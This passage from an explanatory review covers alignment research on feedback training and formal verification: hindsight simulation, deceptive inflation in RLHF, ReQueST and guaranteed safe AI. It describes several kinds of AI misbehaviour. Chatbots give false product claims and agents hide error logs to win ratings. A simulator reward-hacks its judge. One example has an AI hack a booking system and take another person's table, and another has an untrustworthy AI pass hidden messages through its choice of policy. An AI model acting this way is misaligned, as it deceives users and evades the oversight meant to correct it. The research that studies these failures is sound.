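Here b(s | z) is the probability she gives to s after the conversation, and P(s) is its probability in the simulator's world model. The chatbot's words affect EU in both formulas because they affect what she buys. They also affect how good she expects the purchase to be, but this changes only the foresight value.

In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and her utility is 0. If it falsely recommends one of the sets, she buys something that fails her requirement, and her utility is −1. Suppose that she is 90% confident in the false claim, and that a suitable set would have a utility of 1.

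| What the chatbot tells her | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate simulator | Hindsight value, simulator wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| That one set has 8K | 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 |

Foresight feedback rewards the false claim, while hindsight feedback rewards the truth, even if the simulator wrongly shows the TV as having 8K one time in five. A more persuasive chatbot could raise the foresight value towards 1, but it couldn't change the simulator's error rate as long as developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input.

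The simulator must still be somewhat accurate. If this simulator were wrong more than half the time, the false claim would score above zero. A chatbot can also exploit a simulator's fixed errors without influencing them. For example, if the simulator assumes that any television with an unspecified resolution is 8K, the chatbot may learn to recommend those televisions. Simulated hindsight therefore stops rewarding the chatbot for misleading the rater about outcomes, but it can still reward the chatbot for steering her towards whatever the simulator overrates.

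Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A user talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, a world model simulates the result, and the user rates the chatbot after seeing that result. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

### Tests on shoppers

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot had a list of each option's features, and the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes and gave the ratings. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and trained chatbots with both PPO and DPO.

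The true utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if her purchase didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 would give a utility of 0.77. The researchers rescaled satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1. The results below are for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. "Hindsight" means that the customer learned about the item she had bought.

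| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Since a customer who bought nothing would have scored 0, these chatbots ended up worse than useless. Restaurant and course advice showed the same pattern. The last row supports the claim that the simulator can be imperfect, because the chatbot's own small model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one and still produced a positive utility. (Training on feedback can also distort a model's own forecasts, which would matter if developers used the trained chatbot as the simulator.)

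In another study, 200 people each talked to one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO. Each person needed an item that met a requirement, asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
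|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer relying on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice. This is the paper's most persuasive result because the raters were real people, although they spent no money of their own and the chatbots' answers were written in advance.

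Training on shopping alone also changed how Llama-3-8B performed on unrelated tests. On TrustLLM, which tests trustworthiness, its average score for avoiding made-up information was 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS. It refused 62% of requests for private information before the training, 58% after RLHF and 71% after RLHS. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, its accuracy at question answering fell from 0.57 to 0.50 with RLHF and rose to 0.58 with RLHS. Most of these changes are small, but the declines with RLHF suggest that a habit of misleading customers may spread beyond shopping.

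Looking back on a purchase doesn't show a customer what the alternatives were like. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, it had the racks she wanted, and she had no way to discover that she had overpaid. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the customer all the information. This works for comparing three dishwashers, but someone choosing a career can't see how every alternative would have gone.

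### When raters can't see what the system did

Liang and colleagues contrast their subject, people who mispredict the future, with earlier research on people who can't fully observe what an AI system does. The difference is smaller in their experiments than in principle. Whether a television has 8K is a present fact, and the customer got it wrong because she couldn't see the product list that the chatbot could see. The experiments show that hindsight exposes hidden facts, but they don't test forecasts that are difficult for everyone, such as whether a diet will still be working in five years.

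*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a system when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log. If an installation fails, the agent can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Suppose a failure is worth −2 to the user if she knows about it and −6 if she doesn't, because she will rely on software that isn't there. A rater who finds no message assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent never having tried to install the program, which is worth 0. The rater therefore values an empty log at −6p. If p is below one third, that is better than −2, and RLHF will train the agent to hide its errors.

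More suspicious raters would prevent this but cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally prints no message, but the agent can choose to print a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If raters suspect that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print the log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

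They call hiding errors *deceptive inflation*, in which the policy gets higher ratings than the best policy would and raters overestimate it more. They call printing the long log *overjustification*, in which raters underestimate the policy less than they would the best policy, but it earns less true reward. They proved that one or both must occur whenever the policy that RLHF favours does not earn the most true reward and the best policy does not get the highest ratings. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. A policy's average rating minus its average true reward equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that RLHF favours than for the best policy, because the favoured policy has a higher rating and a lower true reward. Raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

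If developers knew what raters believed when they saw each log, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one success to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no number of ratings can show how much the rater would object to switching them off. Without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the reward.

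Nobody forms beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer, so this correction would be hard to apply to a real system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a rater's beliefs with a short list of features that she cares about. If εᵢ(o) is how strongly she believes feature i is present when she sees o, and Rᵢ is how much she values it, then

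rating of o = Σᵢ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

They illustrate the problem with an experiment from 2017 in which researchers used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but on video it looked as if it was holding it, and raters approved. Suppose that such a video gets a rating of 1. A system that looks only at what happened will conclude that the rater likes hands to be in front of balls. A system that knows she believed the ball was in the hand can write

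1 = R(grasped) + R(in front)

If a second video clearly shows the hand in front of the ball without holding it, and she rates that 0, then R(in front) is 0 and R(grasped) is 1. In general, the ratings determine her values if her beliefs about the videos vary enough to separate the features. Lang and Forré also show that developers don't need to know her exact list of features, as long as they use a model that can express it. They suggest that a large language model's internal representations might provide such a model, but they haven't tested this.

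In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on how reward learning fails when people's feedback is wrong, Dragan (2024) describes a user who asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with hers. She sees that she has a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, unaware that someone else has lost theirs. Dragan points out that keeping a system uncertain about the reward, as Russell recommends, helps when a feature such as emojis happens to appear in responses that people like, but not when feedback is systematically wrong. If every user approves of a table obtained this way, more ratings will only make the system more confident.

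Simulated hindsight wouldn't necessarily help either. The user would see herself enjoying dinner and would approve again. Her answer could change only if the simulation included the people who arrived to find their table gone, and a designer would have to realise that they belonged in it. The utility that Liang and colleagues define covers only what happens to the user.

### Asking about behaviour before it happens

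RLHS shows people the results of advice that a chatbot has already given. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed showing people things that a system might do, so that it can learn about dangerous situations without entering them. Their method, ReQueST, trains a world model on recorded behaviour and uses it to invent short sequences of events. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. To choose a sequence τ to ask about, ReQueST maximises

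J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is how likely the world model considers the sequence, λ sets how much realism matters, and J(τ) is a measure of how informative the labels would be. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn. They search for behaviour that

- the networks disagree about,
- the reward model rates highly, since some of it may be reward hacking,
- the reward model rates as very bad, so that the person can confirm what is unsafe, or
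- differs most from anything that she has labelled so far.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and much closer to it in the final test. ReQueST had the user label positions all over the map, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that could use only positions visited in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also caught a case of reward hacking in advance. From a few early examples, the reward model had learned to give high rewards for continuing past the goal. When ReQueST searched for highly rated behaviour, it selected positions beyond the goal, and the user's labels corrected the mistake.

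The trap resembles the lava that Alice didn't foresee in the inverse reward design example. With ReQueST, she would answer questions about lava before the robot leaves the laboratory. This requires a world model that can simulate lava, and she won't be asked about any danger the model leaves out.

The map test was easy in this respect because the researchers supplied the rules of movement, and each question concerned a single step to any point on the map. The test shows the value of asking about places a system hasn't been, but not how well the method copes with a poor world model. A car-racing game was more demanding because ReQueST had to learn its world model from images. It worked best there when it asked only about sequences that were possible according to the model, since unrealistic ones were hard to interpret. ReQueST again did better than the methods it was compared with.

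All the users in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unable to judge behaviour, even when they can see it, if its effects are very long-term, as in managing a public transport system or giving a series of drug treatments. Collecting data for the world model may also take the system into unsafe states, unless developers use recordings of safe behaviour.

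### Simulated raters and shared blind spots

Most of the evidence for hindsight training also comes from simulated raters. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customers by asking 30 people to judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer in all ten, and the simulated customers' purchases matched those of people 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement. If the simulated customer agreed with the majority only three times in four, it would still match the majority in all ten about 6% of the time.

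Simulated people do worse when a task depends on individual preferences or mistakes. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, compared a simulated user with records of five AI researchers correcting their assistants. When a researcher had made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it about 67% of the time. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked language models to play students with a particular misconception. After receiving feedback, the models dropped the misconception and solved the problem afresh, even if the feedback addressed a different mistake. A simulated rater that behaved this way would be a poor predictor of how long a real person stays misled.

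Training models specifically to imitate people may help. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 64.6 on 23 tests of human simulation, about the same as the leading general-purpose models of the time. Its developers used another language model to judge how human its behaviour was, and the simulator began to produce behaviour aimed at the judge. They had to add a detector to penalise this reward hacking. Developers who use such a simulator to prevent reward hacking in a chatbot therefore need to check the simulator for it too.

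A language model that acts as the rater and also simulates the outcome may make the same mistake in both roles. If it wrongly treats a supplement as harmless, it will simulate a healthy customer and then approve of the advice. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examines a similar concern about agents that simulate the effects of possible actions before scoring them, which is that the simulations only restate information the agent already has. One experiment gives each agent simulations written by a different model, to test whether simulations help when they contain information the agent lacks.

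This may explain why Llama-2-7B could serve as its own simulator in the shopping task. To show whether a purchase was suitable, the simulator presumably needed the product's real features, which the customer didn't know. The model only had to pass on a fact from a list, which it could do without understanding the world better than the rater. No such list exists for the effects of medical or career advice, so a simulator would have to predict them well to help the rater.

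*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) attempts this harder kind of simulation. A language model projects the long-term consequences of an answer, then uses them to improve the answer. One test recreated the decision behind the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed cars to cheat on pollution tests. The researchers left out names and dates so that the model wouldn't just recall what had happened. Its first answer would have helped the company to cheat, but its answer after the simulation included warnings about the legal and reputational risks. This shows that a model can fail to use relevant knowledge until something prompts it to consider consequences. The test is weak evidence of foresight, however, because the scandal is so famous that a model might recognise it without the names.

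The evidence for RLHS still seems to come from the original experiments, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Research in 2026 has focused more on whether immediate ratings differ from later ones in ordinary use.

### How far ahead to look

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected real hindsight feedback with a browser extension. It prompted people to rate a chatbot's answer straight away, and again when they opened an email on a related subject. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot described, then learned that it was no longer in force.

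Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This is weak statistical evidence, since the study compared ratings on several dimensions and no other change was significant. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on a related subject doesn't prove that someone acted on the advice. The study shows that developers can collect delayed ratings in everyday use, but it is too small to establish how much they usually differ from immediate ones.

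Two larger experiments suggest that two days may be too short a wait. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they talked to chatbots that either sought or avoided a personal relationship with them. Chatbots that sought one improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more during a conversation, but this benefit shrank with repetition and did not lead to better psychological or social health. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults, and those who used AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. A rating of any single answer would be unlikely to capture the effect named in the title, because it concerns people's relationships with one another.

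Advice of this kind affects what people do. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, blames this kind of advice on the use of ratings from single sessions. These ratings are cheap to collect, but they favour responses that feel supportive at the time over ones that involve discomfort or disagreement.

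Looking further ahead reduces this bias, and Liang and colleagues calculated by how much. If a simulation stops after N steps, the part that the rater doesn't see can change the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. Suppose that a step is one day, daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each day counts 1% less than the previous one. The largest possible difference in total value is then 100. A simulation of 30 days leaves up to 73 of this unseen, and a simulation of a year leaves about 2.5.

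The formula assumes that the simulation is accurate, but forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. A developer has to choose between a short simulation that omits the most important effects and a long one that may get them wrong. She could instead have a far-sighted overseer approve the system's individual steps, but the overseer would then have to do the forecasting. Choosing γ is also a value judgement, because γ sets how much outcomes next year count compared with outcomes tomorrow.

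*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who optimise for long-term outcomes must state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. It warns that replacing people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of their long-term good would be paternalistic. In Dragan's example, a person who wants to quit an addiction may still give a low rating to a chatbot that discourages her from giving in to a craving. Hindsight could correct this if she later regretted giving in. But if a chatbot had encouraged her to give in and this had changed what she wanted, she might still approve of it afterwards. Gebreegziabher and colleagues record a person's immediate and later ratings and do not treat either as the correct one.

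## Can a formal world model be used to write and verify a safety specification?

Designers and raters usually don't write down their forecasts, so nobody else can check them. They could instead write a mathematical model of the effects of an AI system's actions, specify in the model's terms which risks are acceptable, and let the system act only after a computer has proved that it stays within those limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this approach *guaranteed safe AI*. Engineers already build such models for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they understand well. Critics doubt that anyone can build one for a powerful AI system in the open world.

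### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define the approach's three parts as mathematical functions.

| Part | What it takes in | What it gives back |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | Probabilities for the next state and for what the system will observe |
| Safety specification | A policy and a world model | A number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident |
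| Verifier | The same policy and world model | That number, or limits on it |

A system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output falls within an acceptable range, which society should ideally choose by collective deliberation. Nobody needs to understand how the AI system that proposed the policy works, because the verifier checks the policy itself.

The world model may give a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a model of a road might give a 1% chance that a tyre bursts, but no probabilities for whether a pedestrian waits or crosses. The verifier must then show that the car's policy is acceptable in both cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because they doubt that a model could predict it accurately and still be readable.

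The model must also be causal. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a system may learn that poor visibility is correlated with more collisions, but safety engineers need to know how worsening visibility changes the risk.

A specification can limit how much more likely harm may become than if the system did nothing, an example that Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). If ρ stands for the dynamics and δ for the largest acceptable increase in risk, the limit is

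ρ(harm | π) − ρ(harm | do nothing) ≤ δ, for every ρ that the world model allows

Unlike many reward functions, this specification can be met in full. Once the added risk is below δ, the system gains nothing by reducing it further. A cap on revenue and engagement would likewise have stopped the content recommender from sacrificing diversity. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with no upper limit.

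### A worked example: the cold room

Suppose a hospital's vaccines spoil if their cold room gets warmer than 8°C. The thermostat is currently set to run the cooler every hour. To save electricity, an AI system proposes a policy of leaving the cooler off for the next hour if the room is at 4°C or below and running it otherwise.

Engineers write a world model with three assumptions about each hour:

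- With the cooler off, the room warms by between 0 and 2 degrees, depending on how often staff open the door. The model gives no probabilities for this.
- When the controller tries to run the cooler, it starts with a probability of at least 0.99 and brings the room to between 2°C and 4°C. If it doesn't start, the room warms as if the cooler were off.
- Failures in different hours are independent of one another.

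The specification covers one day that starts with the temperature at 4°C or below. "Doing nothing" means keeping the thermostat, and δ is 0.01, so the new policy may raise the risk of spoiled vaccines by at most one percentage point.

The verifier assumes that staff open the door as often as the model allows. An hour with the cooler off then takes the room from 4°C to 6°C. One failure takes it to 8°C, which is still safe, so the vaccines spoil only if the cooler fails twice in a row. A day has 23 pairs of consecutive hours, and the probability that the cooler fails in both hours of a given pair is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the total risk is at most 23 × 0.0001 = 0.0023. The thermostat's risk can't be less than zero, so the new policy adds at most 0.23 percentage points of risk and passes.

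The highest possible risk in this model is only about half that, because the policy leaves the cooler off after every successful run, which gives it fewer chances to fail twice in a row. The proof is still valid, since a safety bound only has to be at least as high as the risk. If the hospital had set δ at 0.001, no proof would exist, and the AI would need a more cautious policy. For example, it could leave the cooler off only at 2°C, so that it would take three failures in a row to spoil the vaccines.

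The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of δ. If "doing nothing" meant switching the cooler off for the day, a policy of never cooling the room would add no risk and would pass. The specification doesn't cover electricity, so the hospital needs a separate objective for it. An error in that objective can't push the risk to the vaccines above the limit, as long as the world model is right.

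### Weaker and stronger versions

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A pool of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
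| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical formulas that contain learned concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
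| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that an AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Such sampling, starting where failure seems most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
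| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The cold room's world model and specification are at level 3, and its verifier is at level 10. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. However, a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model, because even a perfect proof about a simulator that nobody can inspect may not hold for the real room.

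Engineers can write models by hand for well-understood systems. For more complex ones, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write *probabilistic programs*, which include chance events and which people can read. Another option is a neural network trained to estimate how probable each causal theory is, given the data. A single system can use a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

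It is easy to specify that a temperature must not exceed 8°C, but much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against giving advice the chatbot believes to be harmful would avoid this need, but it would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes.

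Guarantees also weaken with time. Suppose a policy is certain to be safe according to the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The policy will then be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, a proof based on it guarantees a 99.76% chance of safety over a day but only 42% over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. Repeating the same proof every day would not improve the figure for the year, so the benefit has to come from checking the model against events between verifications. They also recommend monitoring the system for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

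### The Open Agency Architecture

David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had already proposed a more ambitious system in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. It would model enough of the world to protect humanity from the dangers of advanced AI. According to Segerie and Kolly's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, the name reflects the number of people involved, which would make the system more like an international agency than a single agent.

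The scheme separates descriptions of the world from descriptions of what people want, and improves them in turn. AI services called *modellers* build a shared causal model from data and people's ideas. Other services, called *elicitors*, help the people affected to express their wishes in the model's terms. For the hospital scheduler, the process might go like this:

1. The modellers predict what each way of booking appointments would lead to. Some of them look for predictions that fit the model but would surprise people, such as patients who never come back after the hospital turns them away. Staff either correct the model or learn something about their patients.
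2. The managers ask for an average wait of less than 30 days, and an elicitor writes this as a formula.
3. Another elicitor looks for a predicted outcome that satisfies the formula but that the managers would probably hate. It finds one in which the wait is 20 days because complex cases go untreated.
4. The managers add that nobody may leave the waiting list without treatment.
5. The modellers discover that some patients leave the list because another hospital has treated them. The managers' condition now forbids something harmless, so the elicitors ask them to restate it in terms of the new model.

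Dietrich and de Blanc studied the problem in step 5. Davidad treats it as record-keeping, with software that would track every version of the model and of people's preferences. When the model changed, the preferences would have to be "rebased", a programmers' term for reapplying changes to a newer version of a program. The software would record that a preference needs attention, but people would still have to decide what they want in the new model's terms.

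Like ReQueST, the process shows people predicted outcomes before anything happens, and neither method can reveal consequences that the model leaves out.

Once the model and the preferences are ready, a training process looks for policies that perform well in the model according to those preferences, while a verified simulator searches for ways each policy could go wrong. A *bargaining solver* then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy. It selects a policy for which any alternative that is better for one stakeholder is worse for another. The stakeholders receive reports on this policy and on what would happen without it, and decide together whether to deploy it.

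Davidad wanted a formal property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. He did not aim for anything like Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. He compared such a property to laws, which have reduced harm by drawing clear lines.

The plan rests on several hypotheses, including that people can build and understand a sufficiently accurate world model and that a short list of measurable features is enough to specify safety. Davidad expected that if any of these proved false, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if the modellers visibly fail to produce a useful model, but less so if the model looks complete and omits something important. In 2024 he added a note that his plan for a government research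 programme had largely replaced this draft.

### What became of the British programme

Safeguarded AI is a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with £59 million in backing, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA published the first plan in early 2024, with Dalrymple as director. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper* that verifies what it does.

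ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning capabilities the method needed, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

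Nora Ammann, the programme director, published the revised plan in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to tools for building models and proofs, including a common mathematical language for many kinds of model and a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. The plan no longer aims for an early international agreement about gatekeepers, which Ammann thinks has become less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient.

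Much of the plan concerns people's role. If AI systems write the proofs and a small, trusted program checks them, the remaining risk lies mostly in the specification and the assumptions. Ammann therefore wants software that helps people express their goals and knowledge they have never put into words, and shows them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme also funds research on how groups with different interests can agree on acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods that work when their preferences are only partly known. In the cold room, the proof shows that the added risk is at most 0.23 percentage points, but the hospital, its patients and whoever pays for the vaccines still have to decide whether that is low enough.

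The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million for three to six teams to build software with proofs of its security, and for one independent team to attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. ARIA notes that proofs used to take too much work for general use. Verifying the 9,300 lines of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years. On a benchmark published in 2025, AI models produced verified programs from specifications alone in 82% of tasks in one programming language and 27% in another, and models have improved since.

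Software is also easier to model than the open world. ARIA limits its claims to attacks that consist of sending data to code, and argues that engineers could in principle describe every way such an attack might work. It estimates that these attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Its claims don't cover tricking staff, tampering with suppliers' products or misconfiguring systems. A misconfiguration connected Anthropic's security tests to the live internet, so a perfect proof about the test software might not have prevented those incidents.

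### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote the most detailed criticisms that Ammann answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that proofs apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that most serious AI threats involve systems too complex to represent well. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that its software would run as designed, not that the landing would succeed or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions that a precise model would need.

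Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be precise. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps for much that could not. In the cold room, nobody knows how often staff will open the door, but the proof holds as long as the room never warms by more than 2 degrees in an hour. The starting temperature can also be anything at or below 4°C.

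A model can be too cautious to be useful. If the engineers allowed for a power cut of any length at any hour, the room could overheat under every policy, and the verifier could not limit the risk for any of them. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can build models broad enough to include what really happens and narrow enough for a useful policy to pass. They probably can for the door. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that this is feasible for interesting problems.

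Ammann and her critics also disagree about machines that make DNA. Ammann summarises Dickson as arguing that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require a molecular simulation of a whole human body. She answers that it would be enough to model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the outer membrane of a human cell, and check whether any of the viral proteins could help the virus get through. This test is cautious, so it would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss other dangers, such as toxins and crop diseases.

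Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that proving DNA safe for people would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He was criticising a proposal by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied that they never meant the DNA synthesis machine to judge safety. A board of experts would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is far easier to verify because the proof covers the machine's actions and not their effects. The board would still have to predict which sequences are safe.

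Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone who doubts that an AI system is safe must then be convinced that the model matches reality. In the cold room example, the engineers assumed that the cooler's failures are independent, but a power cut can cause several in a row. If one failure has a 50% chance of leading to another in the next hour, the risk over a day could reach about 5%, more than twenty times the proven limit, even with no mistake in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent their time asking directly which threats worry them and why those threats would or wouldn't occur.

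According to Ammann, every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least requires people to write them down. An electrician who read the hospital's model could object to the assumption of independence, but a neural network trained on months of normal operation might contain the same assumption where nobody would find it. This is an advantage, but only if a reader notices the mistake. Writing the assumptions down is also compatible with what Hatfield-Dodds recommends, since listing the ways a cooler can fail is a form of threat modelling.

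Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. But this shows only that the AI could have such a model, while the method requires one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and readable.

Hatfield-Dodds also considers large neural networks far too big to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but says the proofs are not about such networks. In the cold room example, a very large AI could invent the policy, and the verifier would check only a one-line rule. An untrustworthy AI might still use its choice of rule to pass on a hidden message. If 1,024 rules satisfied the specification, choosing one could convey 10 bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one, so that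 the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys one bit. That would suit a narrow technical problem, but not a request for a report or a conversation.

Ammann accepts limits of this kind and considers the method unsuitable for chatbots, chaotic systems, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science, and argues that many narrow applications could together protect a large part of society. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings when asked whether the method is feasible, but the dangers of AI in general when asked why it matters. This criticism applies to claims that the method could make advanced AI safe as a whole, but less to Ammann's narrower claim that the method deserves investment alongside others. Hatfield-Dodds also supports a mix of research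 that includes formal verification.

He adds that monitoring a system for surprises would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. But the guarantee covers only worlds that the model allows, so a monitor is still needed to detect when the real world doesn't fit the model. If the monitor finds two failed hours in a row more often than it would if failures were independent, the hospital can go back to the thermostat. Ammann describes a version in which the verifier looks only a few steps ahead, checking that the advanced controller won't take the system beyond the point where a simple backup could return it to safety.

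The critics also disagree with Ammann about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI will get better at finding proofs, but expects modelling and specification to remain the bottleneck until AI is too dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and find counterexamples while human experts stay in charge. Events since then have partly supported both. AI has become good enough at proofs for ARIA to rebuild its programme around them, yet Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

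### What a proof cannot certify

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain why this difficulty may be permanent. They distinguish three gaps that can let bad software pass its checks:

- The *requirement gap* lies between what people want and what they have written down.
- The *model gap* lies between the real world and the model of it.
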